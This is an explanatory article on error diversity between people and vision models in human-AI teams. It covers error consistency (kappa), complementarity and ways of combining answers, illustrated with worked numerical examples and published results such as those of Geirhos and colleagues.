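# Error diversity between humans and vision models in human-AI teams

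## What it means for a person and a model to err on different images

Error diversity between a person and a vision model is the degree to which they misclassify different images, given how often each errs. It matters when both examine the same image, such as a chest X-ray, and a single answer is needed. A second opinion adds little if it is wrong on exactly the same images as the first. If the person and the model err on different images, each can in principle correct the other, and the pair can be more accurate than either alone.

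Most of the research concerns image classification, which means giving an image one label from a fixed list. The list may hold two labels (fracture or no fracture), sixteen everyday categories such as car, dog and chair, or the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test vision models. A vision model here is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from labelled examples to output such a label. Researchers check each answer against a reference label that they treat as the truth, though in medicine the reference may be only the consensus of several experts. Accuracy is the share of images on which the answer matches the reference.

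Accuracy does not show which images were misclassified. A person and a model that each misclassify 15% of a set of images may get the same images wrong or entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compared how people and neural networks classified the same images, trial by trial.

### The four outcomes

Each image has four possible outcomes. The person and the model may both be right, only the person may be wrong (a human-only error), only the model may be wrong (a model-only error), or both may be wrong (a shared error). The comparison uses the answer the person gave alone, because the two records are no longer separate once the person has seen the model's answer.

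In an invented example that later sections also use, a person and a model classify the same 1,000 images. The person gets 200 wrong (80% accuracy) and the model gets 150 wrong (85% accuracy). Both are wrong on 60 images, so only the person is wrong on 140, only the model is wrong on 90, and both are right on 710.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 710 | 90 (model-only errors) | 800 |
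| Person wrong | 140 (human-only errors) | 60 (shared errors) | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Real images that most people get wrong but most models get right are easy to find, as are images with the opposite pattern. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) added visual noise to photographs and collected answers from people and five neural networks. On some pictures of birds, boats, bears and ovens, at most one of six people was right, while at least four of the five networks were. On some pictures of cars, cats and bears, all six people were right and confident, while at most one network was right. Bears appear in both groups, so the kind of object alone does not determine whether people or networks fail.

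In the invented example, at least one member is right on 710 + 140 + 90 = 940 images. This gives an either-right accuracy of 94%, which no rule that picks one of the two answers can exceed, and reaching it would require always knowing which member to believe. Kim (2026) studied groups of language models in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* and calls the same quantity an oracle, warning that it is "not a real aggregator". Kim's results support this warning. In every group of three models examined, some member was right on a question that the strongest member got wrong, yet a majority vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of the groups on one benchmark, 4.68% on a second and 0.61% on a third. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a more realistic ceiling from earlier work, the expected performance of a rational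 agent who has to decide between the human's recommendation and the AI's. Such an agent does not know the truth, so it can at best equal the either-right accuracy.

### Measuring the overlap

The 60 shared errors in the example are twice as many as there would be if the person's and the model's errors were independent. In that case, the model would fail on 15% of the 200 images the person gets wrong, the same as its overall error rate, and they would share 30 errors. Because some images are hard for both, the model is instead wrong on 30% of the images the person gets wrong and only 11% of those the person gets right.

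The obvious summary is the share of images on which the two records agree, either because both are right or because both are wrong. Here that is 710 + 60 = 770 images, or 0.77. On its own the number means little, since accurate classifiers agree most of the time whatever their errors look like. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, give the case of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time: they agree on 90.5% of images by chance alone. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced for comparing people with networks, takes the chance part out. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, to the two right-or-wrong records:

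κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that two independent classifiers with these accuracies are both right, plus the probability that they are both wrong. For the example it is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so

κ = (0.77 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.06 / 0.29 ≈ 0.21.

A κ of 0 means the two members' results overlap as much as chance would give, 1 means they are right and wrong on the same images, and a negative value means they share fewer errors than chance would produce. The example's 0.21 is ordinary for a person and a model. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values from 0.15 to 0.45. The measure's name can be slightly misleading because κ also counts agreement on correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the name, arguing that when both parties are usually right, the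 few errors carry most of the information.

Error correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the same two records. Both *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) and *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) list it among the usual measures of diversity for groups of models. In terms of the four outcomes,

φ = (both right × both wrong − human-only × model-only) / √(person right × person wrong × model right × model wrong)

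and for the example

φ = (710 × 60 − 140 × 90) / √(800 × 200 × 850 × 150) = 30,000 / 142,829 ≈ 0.21.

Athreya and Malladi show that κ is a rescaled covariance, and φ is one too, which is why the two match. Both subtract the 3% of shared errors expected by chance from the 6% observed, then divide the result by different quantities. When the two accuracies are equal, the divisors are equal, so κ equals φ exactly. When the accuracies differ, κ is somewhat closer to zero. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their analysis, citing earlier work that found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement, but the choice between κ and correlation hardly matters for right-or-wrong records with similar accuracies.

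Now keep the accuracies at 80% and 85% and move only the overlap.

| | Independent errors | The example | Fully overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| Human-only errors | 170 | 140 | 50 |
| Model-only errors | 120 | 90 | 0 |
| Either-right accuracy | 97% | 94% | 85% |
| κ | 0 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| φ | 0 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

With the accuracies fixed, the number of shared errors determines everything else in the table. Reducing that number by one adds one human-only error and one model-only error, and raises the either-right accuracy by a tenth of a point. In the last column, the person fails on every image that the model fails on and on 50 others, so the person cannot correct any of the model's errors.

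That column also shows a weakness of κ, which is only 0.83 even though the errors overlap as much as the accuracies allow. The share of images on which two records agree can be at most 1 minus the gap between their accuracies, which is 0.95 here, and a wider gap lowers the maximum κ further. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, therefore warn against reading κ without the accuracies, since a low value may reflect a gap in skill as much as a difference in which images are hard. If exactly one classifier is perfect, κ is 0 whatever errors the other makes, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined.

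The same work offers an intuitive way to interpret κ. Suppose one classifier copies the other's right-or-wrong result on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the copied share. In the example, where the accuracies differ slightly, that share is about 19% if the model copies the person and 24% if the person copies the model. Klein and colleagues also found that κ is noisy. In their simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images, which is a lot to show one volunteer. A difference between 0.2 and 0.3 in a small study may therefore be due to noise.

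Cruder measures of diversity are worse because they mostly track accuracy. One that Kim examined is the share of items that at least one member of a pair gets wrong, which is 29% in the example. Across groups of language models, this share rose and fell almost exactly with the average error rate (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). Swapping in a worse model would therefore raise "diversity" by this measure without making anyone's errors easier to correct.

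### What a team must do to gain

Suppose the person and the model must give one joint answer per image, and they keep any answer they agree on. The team is then right on the 710 images that both get right and wrong on the 60 that both get wrong, whichever answer it picks. Its accuracy therefore depends on the other 230, where exactly one member is right. If the team picks the correct answer on a share q of these, its accuracy is 71% + 23% × q.

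If the team always follows the model, q is 140/230, or 61%, and the team's accuracy is 85%, the same as the model's. The team therefore beats the model alone only if it picks the right member more than 61% of the time. Tossing a coin on each of the 230 images gives 82.5%, which is better than the person but worse than the model. The team beats the person alone if q is above 90/230, or 39%.

The break-even rate follows from two quantities, the gap between the accuracies and the share of images that exactly one member gets right:

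break-even rate = ½ + accuracy gap / (2 × share of images with exactly one member right)

With a gap of 0.05 and a share of 0.23, this gives a rate of 0.61. If the errors were independent, the share would be 0.29 and the rate 0.59, which is only slightly easier to reach. Independence would mainly increase the number of model-only errors available to correct, from 90 to 120. If the errors overlapped fully, the rate would be 100%, and even a perfect picker could only match the model.

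It may be more natural to think of a person who starts from the model's answer and sometimes overrules it. Each overruling that corrects a model-only error adds one image to those the team gets right, and each one that discards a right answer removes one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general result for two-label tasks. If the model is the more accurate member and the team never departs from an answer the two share, the team beats both members if and only if the person's overrulings are right more often than wrong. This is because the team's accuracy minus the model's equals the share of images on which the person rightly overrules the model minus the share on which the person wrongly does so. If that difference is positive, the team beats the model, and therefore also the less accurate person.

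A person can therefore catch many of the model's errors and still make the team less accurate than the model alone. Suppose the person in the example overrules the model on 70 of the 90 model-only errors (78%), but also on 80 of the 140 images where the model was right and the person wrong. The team loses ten images on balance and ends at 84%, below the model. A person who overrules the model less often, catching 50 of the 90 errors and wrongly overruling it on 40 of the 140 images, brings the team to 86%.

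People may change an answer after seeing the model agree with it, so the assumption that a team keeps its shared answers does not always hold. Campagner and colleagues extend the condition to cover such changes. The net gain from overrulings must then exceed the net loss on agreed answers, which is the right answers the team abandons minus the wrong ones it corrects.

### When both answers are wrong but different

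When a person and a model disagree, one of them must be right if there are only two labels, but with sixteen or a thousand, both can be wrong. For example, the person may call a blurred wolf a dog while the model calls it a fox. κ and φ don't distinguish this from both giving the same wrong answer, because they use only whether each answer was right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) consider this a defect because it makes two classifiers look more similar than they are. They propose a measure for language models that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

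Suppose the person and the model give different wrong labels on 40 of their 60 shared errors. The person then sees 270 disagreements instead of 230 and cannot tell which 40 have no right answer to pick. Even perfect picking would succeed on only 230 of the 270, or 85%. The break-even point is still 140 right picks, but it falls to 52% as a share of all disagreements. A study that measures success over all disagreements therefore needs a different threshold from one that counts only images where exactly one of the two is right. The other 20 shared errors are harder to notice because both give the same wrong label, so nothing prompts a second look.

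Seeing a disagreement can also help a team. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a team with several classes to choose from may settle on a label that neither member first proposed. A person who sees "fox" next to "dog" might look again and decide on "wolf". The either-right accuracy is therefore a ceiling only for rules that pick between the two answers, and a team that deliberates could in principle exceed it.

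### Complementarity and its yardsticks

Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than its better member. In the example, the team must exceed 85%, not just the person's 80%. Ferrario and colleagues write the definition as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given set of images and object to how much it omits. A team qualifies whether it gets one more image in a thousand right or ninety more, and it qualifies even with very low accuracy if its members are less accurate alone. The definition also leaves out the time and effort that the person spent.

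Studies do not all use this standard. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish synergy, their word for complementarity, from human augmentation, which requires only that the team beat the person alone. Across 106 experiments on many kinds of task, they found that teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better of person and AI by 0.23. The invented team that ended at 84% would likewise pass the test for augmentation but fail the one for synergy. Steyvers and colleagues use a third test, in which the combined answers of a person and a model must beat those of two people and also those of two models. This test is sensible for choosing a second reader, but a pair can pass or fail it whether or not a person would gain from working with a model's advice.

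*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why complementarity can fail. The first is that the errors may offer no potential for it, as in the fully overlapping case, where no way of choosing between the two answers would help. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for forecasting. It finds that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain and that current models do not naturally have the error correlations a gain would require. The second reason is that the potential may exist but the person may fail to use it, following the model where it is wrong and overruling it where it is right. Steyvers and Kumar suggest telling the two apart by statistically combining the person's and the model's separate answers and comparing the result with what the person decides after seeing the model's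 advice. If the statistical combination produces a gain and the person's decision does not, the errors were diverse enough and the problem is how the person used the advice.

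## Three views of what a vision model's errors should look like

Researchers disagree about whether designers should aim first for diverse errors or for advice that people can use well. Some want models whose errors differ as much as possible from people's. Others want models that make the same mistakes as people, so that people know what to expect. A third group thinks this choice matters less than the procedure for combining the person's answer with the model's.

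### The case for different errors

The argument comes from ensembles, which are groups of models whose answers a program combines, and from older mathematics about juries. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the mechanism the "cancellation of errors". Suppose three classifiers choose between two labels for each image, and a majority vote decides. If each classifier is wrong on 20% of the images, independently of the others, at least two are wrong on 10.4% of the images, so the vote is wrong on 10.4%. If each still has a 20% error rate but exactly two are wrong whenever any of them is, the vote is wrong on 30% of the images, which is worse than any of the classifiers alone.

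The Marquis de Condorcet proved the corresponding result for juries in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, a larger majority is more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why real jurors are rarely independent, even if they never speak to each other. They see the same evidence, think in the same concepts and work under the same conditions, and each of these tends to make their errors coincide. Two radiologists reading a blurred X-ray share the blur, much of their training and a human visual system. A model reading the same X-ray lacks the human visual system, which is a reason to expect its errors to overlap less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's would. This may not hold, because people usually supply the labels that a model learns from.

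This reasoning implies that a weaker partner can be more useful than a stronger one. Suppose the person from the running example, who gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, could work with either of two partners. The stronger partner gets 150 wrong, but 130 of those are among the person's 200. It can correct at most 70 of the person's errors, so the pair's either-right accuracy is 87%. The weaker partner gets 250 wrong, but its errors are independent of the person's, so they share only 50. It can correct up to 150 of the person's errors, for an either-right accuracy of 95%. However, it also gets 200 images wrong that the person gets right. To match the 87% that is the best possible result with the stronger partner, the pair must choose the right member on 270 of the 350 images (77%) where exactly one is right.

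Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good advice should be accurate but also "as independent as possible from human judgment". Developers could pursue this by having the model reach its predictions through different mechanisms, or by changing its training objective. The authors note that this goal conflicts with research on building models that imitate how people process what they see. A model that reproduced all of one person's judgements might teach psychologists a great deal, but it would be useless to that person as a second opinion.

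Research on language models gives another reason to pair a model with a person rather than with a second model. Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so a second model may miss what the first one missed. The same may not hold for vision models.

Supporters of diversity weigh it against individual accuracy. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result for numerical estimates, that the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Suppose a person in a photograph is 40 years old. Guesses of 44 and 46 have an average squared error of 26, and so do guesses of 34 and 44. The first pair averages 45, a squared error of 25, while the second averages 39, a squared error of 1. The second pair does better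 because its guesses are further apart and fall on opposite sides of the true age. Spreading them even further would have made each guess less accurate, which is why Wood and colleagues argue for trading diversity off against accuracy and object to maximising it.

The guarantee that averaging does no harm also disappears for labels, because "dog" and "fox" have no average. Wood and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong scoring, the effect of diversity depends on the true labels. Independence is also not always preferable. Steyvers and colleagues show that if one member is far more accurate than the other, a higher correlation between them can help, because a rule can use the weaker member's scores to estimate and subtract the noise that both members share.

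### The case for human-like errors

AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022) reports a conversation in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that a modern Turing test might look for a system that avoids absurd mistakes. The system would still make the kinds of mistakes people make, but never ones they would find funny. He also wondered whether there might be a finite list of types of absurd mistake that engineers could work through.

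Kahneman was discussing how to recognise intelligence. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) applies the idea to advice. If a model built to complement people is right where they struggle, many of its errors will fall on images that almost everyone finds easy. Its users may regard those errors as egregious and stop taking its advice. Earlier work in social psychology, cited in the paper, found that people are more receptive to advisers who resemble them.

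How people judge an adviser could make this worse. Steyvers and Kumar describe evidence that people without feedback estimate a model's ability from the cases where they feel sure of their own answer. A complementary model looks worst in those cases, and its successes come on images where the person is unsure and cannot tell that the model was right. People could therefore judge two equally accurate models very differently.

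Human-like errors are also attractive because people can predict them. People can make a fair guess at which images a human-like model will get wrong by noticing which ones they find hard themselves, then check those and accept the rest. But a model can be predictable without resembling people. If it failed on every photograph taken at night and on nothing else, its users would soon learn this. A human-like model also offers little help on the images where a person most needs it, because it is likely to get those wrong too.

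Those who want models to make different errors from humans also reply that absurd errors should be the easiest to catch. A person who sees a model label an obvious cat "oven" will overrule it immediately, but a person who shares the model's error has no reason to look again. The dispute is then about whether catching an absurd error makes the person distrust the model's good advice.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turn that worry into a formal model of trust. A person who feels confident keeps their own answer. A person who feels unsure follows the vision model with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which it agrees with them. Suppose the person is confident on 600 of the 1,000 images and right on 570 of those, and alone would be right on 230 of the other 400. One vision model is right on 360 of the 400 unsure images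 but disagrees with the person on 40% of the confident ones. The person therefore follows it only 60% of the time when unsure, and the team's accuracy is about 87.8%. Another model is right on only 320 of the unsure images but disagrees with the person on just 5% of the confident ones, so the person follows it 95% of the time when unsure and the team reaches about 88.6%. If the person had always followed the first model when unsure, the team would have reached 93%.

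Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one model generally cannot be the best possible at both winning trust and correcting errors. The proof assumes the trust rule, so its relevance depends on whether people really follow it. Their remedy is to train two models and switch between them, showing human-like advice where the person is likely to be confident and complementary advice elsewhere. However, if a person is confident and wrong, a model trained to agree with people will tend to repeat the error, and the person gets no warning. This makes no difference in the formal model, where a confident person ignores advice anyway, but real people might sometimes have listened.

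### The ceiling and the floor

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also argue that different errors carry a risk, because they lower the team's worst-case accuracy as well as raising its best-case accuracy. In the best case, the person takes all of the model's correct advice and none of its wrong advice, and the team reaches the either-right accuracy, which is 94% in the running example. In the worst case, the person takes all of the wrong advice and none of the correct advice, and the team is right only where both members are right, which is 71%.

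| | Independent errors | The example | Fully overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (at least one right) | 97% | 94% | 85% |
| Floor (both right) | 68% | 71% | 80% |
| Distance between them | 29 points | 23 points | 5 points |

The ceiling and the floor always add up to the sum of the two accuracies, here 165%, so greater error diversity raises the ceiling and lowers the floor by the same amount. If the members share one fewer error while their accuracies stay fixed, one image that both got wrong and one that both got right become two images that exactly one member gets right. Assuming the team keeps the answers its members agree on, it loses one certain success, but on average it gets more images right if it picks the right member more than half the time when they disagree.

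That is easier to achieve than complementarity, which in the example requires the team to pick correctly 61% of the time. A team that picks correctly 55% of the time would gain a little from more diverse errors but still do worse than the model alone.

The 71% floor is unlikely, because a person would have to trust the model exactly when it is wrong to end up there. A person who accepts everything the model proposes reaches 85%, and one who ignores it stays at 80%. The argument for similarity is stronger if the kind of errors the model makes affects how often people pick the right answer. If they pick correctly 70% of the time with a human-like model but only 45% of the time with a strange one, the strange model's higher ceiling does not help them.

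Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest a human-like model when particular pieces of advice need to influence people, as in especially sensitive decisions, and a complementary model when the aim is to influence as many decisions as possible, because it disagrees with people more often. On a two-label task, the person in the example would get 290 opposing answers if the errors were independent, but only 50 if they overlapped fully. A developer could choose among models of similar accuracy by how closely their errors match people's.

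### The case for looking first at how the answers are joined

Both arguments so far concern the model, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that much also depends on the rule for combining the members' answers. The paper considers yes-or-no questions and members whose confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, the answer is "yes" in 90% of the cases where a member gives "yes" a 90% chance. It proves that any fixed rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate member must follow the same member every time, except where another member is completely certain. Following whichever member is more confident can therefore do worse than the less accurate member, even though both are calibrated.

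An invented set of 125 X-rays shows what can go wrong:

- On 10 images without a fracture, the model gives a 90% chance of one, while the person leans 60% towards "no fracture".
- On 10 others without a fracture, the roles are reversed.
- On 90 images with a fracture, both give a 90% chance of one.
- On the last 15, both lean 60% towards "no fracture", but 10 of the images do show one.

Both members are perfectly calibrated, and each is wrong on 20 images. A rule that follows the more confident member is wrong on 30, because the more confident member is wrong on all 20 images where they disagree, and both are wrong on another 10. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same 30 errors. Each member's confidence is accurate over all its cases, but misleading when the other member disagrees.

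Peng and colleagues identify two conditions behind methods that do succeed. One is independence, which nobody can guarantee for a person and a model. The other is data on how the members have answered the same cases, which can be used to learn when to trust each member. The overlap therefore still matters, but the theorem shows that a pair with diverse errors can lose accuracy if nobody has measured where those errors fall.

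Some doctors reach a similar position from practice. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told the society. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, the editorial warns that merging the work of the AI and the radiologist into one process can lead to automation bias and to its opposite, automation neglect. Rajpurkar and Topol would rather separate the roles. The AI might assemble a patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. Neither arrangement produces two opinions on the same image, so error diversity hardly matters. It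 matters more in their other proposal, which assigns some cases to the AI, some to the radiologist and some to both.

### Four ways to join two answers

When both a person and a model are available to label images, four arrangements are common. They differ in what happens to errors that only one of the two makes.

| Arrangement | Who gives the final answer | Model-only errors | Human-only errors |
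|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic combination | A combination rule | The rule corrects them when it sides with the person | The rule corrects them when it sides with the model |
| Handing some images to the person | The model on the images it keeps, the person on the others | The person corrects those on the images handed over; the others stand | The model prevents those on the images it keeps; the others stand |
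| Advice to a person who decides | The person | The person rejects the advice, or accepts it and leaves an unnoticed error | The person accepts the advice and corrects the error, or keeps the wrong answer |
| Two separate readings with a referee | The two readers if they agree, otherwise the referee | The referee settles them | The referee settles them |

Automatic combination keeps the two judgements separate until the end, so the person cannot defer to the model. In a two-label task, a simple strict rule could report a fracture only if both the person and the model detect one. This removes every false alarm that only one of them raises, but the team also misses every fracture that only one of them misses. A lenient rule, which reports a fracture if either detects one, has the reverse effect. Campagner and colleagues note that, under their assumptions, the strict rule can beat the person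 alone when the disease is rare, and the lenient rule can beat the model alone when the disease is common.

In the second arrangement, which machine-learning researchers call learning to defer, developers train the model to concentrate on images that people tend to get wrong and to hand over to a person those with uncertain predictions. Suppose the model in the running example hands over 300 of the 1,000 images, including 60 of the 90 model-only errors and 30 of the 140 human-only errors. Compared with the model alone, the team gains 60 images and loses 30, so it reaches 88%, and the person looks at fewer than a third of the images. The other 30 model-only errors go unchecked. The result depends on whether the model's uncertainty is higher on the images it gets wrong, which is a different property from low overlap between its errors and the person's. Steyvers and Kumar describe a variant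 in which people help write the rules that assign whole types of case to the person or the model, and so keep control at a higher level.

A model can influence a person's own judgement only when it advises and the person decides. Campagner and colleagues call it "detrimental over-reliance" when someone who was right switches to the model's wrong answer, and "detrimental self-reliance" when someone who was wrong rejects the model's right answer. If the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice, researchers can tell which errors the advice introduced. If the advice appears with the image, they have no separate human answer to compare with, so they can't distinguish a model-only error that the person accepted from an error both would have made independently.

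With two separate readings, neither reader sees the other's answer, and a third reader, the referee, decides when they differ. On a two-label task, the referee in the example would receive 230 images. A referee who is right on 80% of them would bring the team to 89.4%, but nearly a quarter of the images would need a third reading. The referee would not see the 60 images that both readers got wrong. A human referee also has more in common with the first person than with the model, and may side with that person on images where the model was right.

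### What the views disagree about

The arithmetic so far is consistent with all three views. They differ on four questions of fact, and the answers may not all support the same view.

Measuring how independent the errors of people and vision models are would help decide between the three views. If error consistency is close to zero and stays there as models improve, that would favour building on the difference. If it is high or rising, models may come to make human-like errors without anyone designing them to, and people and models will be able to correct fewer of each other's errors. If it varies widely between sets of images, that would support the third view, since a team would need records from its own images before it could choose a rule.

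It is also unclear how much accuracy a pair can gain when a rule combines their answers and no person has to weigh the advice. In the example, the better member's accuracy is 85% and the ceiling is 94%, a gap of nine points. If ordinary rules recover much of that gap, and recover more for pairs with less correlated errors, at least the statistical case for different errors is sound. If the gain depends mainly on the rule, for instance on whether it uses both members' confidence, then how the answers are combined deserves more attention than how much the errors overlap.

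The first two views disagree most directly about whether people notice the model's errors. Those who want the model's errors to differ from people's expect people to catch its strange mistakes and still accept its good advice. If strange mistakes lead people to reject enough good advice to cancel the potential gain in team accuracy, that would favour human-like errors. If how often people let wrong answers stand depends heavily on when they see the advice but little on the kind of error the model makes, that would favour redesigning the procedure.

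The last question is whether any gain survives as models overtake people. Suppose the model in the example improves to 95% while the person stays at 80%, with independent errors. The team's ceiling rises to 99%, but only 40 model-only errors remain, against 190 human-only errors, so the team must pick the right member 83% of the time when the two disagree to beat the model. If people can still find those 40 errors without discarding many right answers, different errors are still useful. If people stop looking, as in what Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap", the person may contribute more by reading the images separately from the model or by handling a separate share of them. Human-like errors help least at this stage. If the person also makes all 50 of the stronger model's errors, similarity may still persuade people to accept good advice, which would bring them closer to 95%,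 but choosing between the two answers cannot take the team above 95%.

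## Whether human and model errors are as independent as they look

When Geirhos and colleagues first measured error consistency (κ) between people and neural networks, the two got almost unrelated sets of images wrong. Newer models' errors are more like people's, but two people's errors are still more alike than a person's and any model's. A low κ seems to favour pairing people with models, but it can also arise because one is far more accurate than the other, because people slip at random or because the test images are unusual. In those cases, the person may be able to correct few of the model's errors.

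### The first measurements

In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed in 2020, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then picked one of 16 categories. Sixteen standard convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small learned filters, classified the same pictures. The networks had learned ImageNet's thousand narrower categories, so the researchers calculated each network's score for "dog", for example, by averaging its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

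The pictures were of four kinds:

- plain colour photographs from ImageNet
- edge images, which look like line drawings
- silhouettes, with the whole object filled in black
- cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock

Ten people classified the altered pictures (1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes each), and two people classified the plain ones.

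On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better at 0.066. It led Brain-Score at the time, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they match primate brains and behaviour. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, reached 0.080. κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S was 0.711.

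Two networks with quite different designs failed on largely the same images, while a person's errors overlapped with a network's little more than they would by chance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that combining several such networks may help less than one would hope. If only overlap matters, a person looks like a much better second opinion for a network than another network does.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, where accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation in κ. Accuracy was unrelated to κ on edge and cue-conflict images, and on plain photographs the more accurate networks made less human-like errors. This last result is weak evidence because it rests on only two people, and because people and networks both classified about 96% of the photographs correctly, which leaves few errors to compare.

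Differences in accuracy may explain the silhouette result more simply than human-like vision does. People classified 75% of the silhouettes correctly and the networks 54% on average. At those accuracies, κ cannot exceed 0.56 even if the errors overlap completely. A network that recognises more silhouettes can reach a higher κ just because its accuracy is closer to people's.

### Larger and newer models

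Geirhos and a larger team extended the comparison to 52 models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Ninety people gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets but still made different errors from people. In many cases κ rose when the training set was ten to a thousand times larger.

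In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) ran the same test on newer models. One was CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text instead of from a fixed list of labels. Others were image generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which they turned into classifiers. To classify an image, they added noise to it and had the generator restore it once for each possible label, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the label whose restored image came closest to the original as the model's answer.

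| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy on the 17 sets | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 56% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | ImageNet and 300 million other images | 83% | 0.17 |
| ViT-22B, 224-pixel version | 4 billion images | 84% | 0.20 |
| ViT-22B, 560-pixel version | 4 billion images | 64% | 0.28 |
| CLIP | 400 million images with text | 71% | 0.28 |
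| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 69% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | Generating images from text | 71% | 0.31 |

From AlexNet to Imagen, κ nearly doubled, but it did not rise steadily with accuracy. Noisy Student was right almost twice as often as AlexNet but had the same κ. The two versions of ViT-22B, a very large network, differ mainly in the image size used in the last stage of training, yet their κ values are almost as far apart as those of AlexNet and CLIP, and the more accurate version is less human-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) notes that behavioural comparisons like this have produced contradictory trends in how closely models match brains, for reasons that remain unclear.

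Changes in training can shift κ with little effect on accuracy. Adding the kind of noise that image generators learn to remove raised ResNet-50's κ from 0.21 to 0.24, while its accuracy rose from 56% to 57%. In the same table, a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it had a κ of 0.24 and an accuracy of 53%, compared with 0.18 and 55% for a matching network without that training. More training data also raised κ, from 0.19 for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images to 0.25 for a similar network trained on 14 million.

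It is less clear whether making a model more human-like in some other respect also makes its errors more human-like. On cue-conflict images, people classify by shape rather than texture 96% of the time, while ResNet-50 does so only 21% of the time. When Jaini and colleagues used the noise in testing as well as training, ResNet-50's share rose to 78%, but its accuracy fell to 43% and its κ to 0.18. Parti, another image generator, classifies by shape 92% of the time but has a κ of only 0.23. An earlier network, CORnet-S, matched brain recordings well but still made errors unlike a person's.

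A more direct approach would be to train a model on people's own judgements, such as which two of three pictures look most alike. None of the models in these comparisons was trained that way, so the comparisons don't show whether it would raise κ. It might not, since two observers can agree on which pictures look alike and still fail on different images. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, suggest training on the errors themselves. They propose a score for how closely two classifiers' patterns of confusion match (for example, how often each mistakes a bear for a cat) and argue that developers could add it to a model's training objective. Their experiments use the score only to compare existing models.

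### What Klein and colleagues found on rechecking

None of the κ values in the table comes with a margin of error. Klein and colleagues went back to the 2021 data to see which conclusions would hold once they added one. Their starting point was the interpretation of κ between equally accurate classifiers as the share of results that one copies from the other. If that share is c, then

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × chance agreement

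Subtracting the chance agreement and dividing by 1 minus the chance agreement, as the formula for κ requires, leaves exactly c.

When the accuracies differ, a second factor enters. If the person is right on a share h of the images and the model on a share m, and the model copies the person's results on a share c, then

κ = c × 2h(1 − h) / (1 − hm − (1 − h)(1 − m))

The fraction equals 1 if the accuracies match. It also equals 1 if the person is right on exactly half the images, whatever the model's accuracy. For this reason, Klein and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing models of different accuracy use test images that people get right about half the time.

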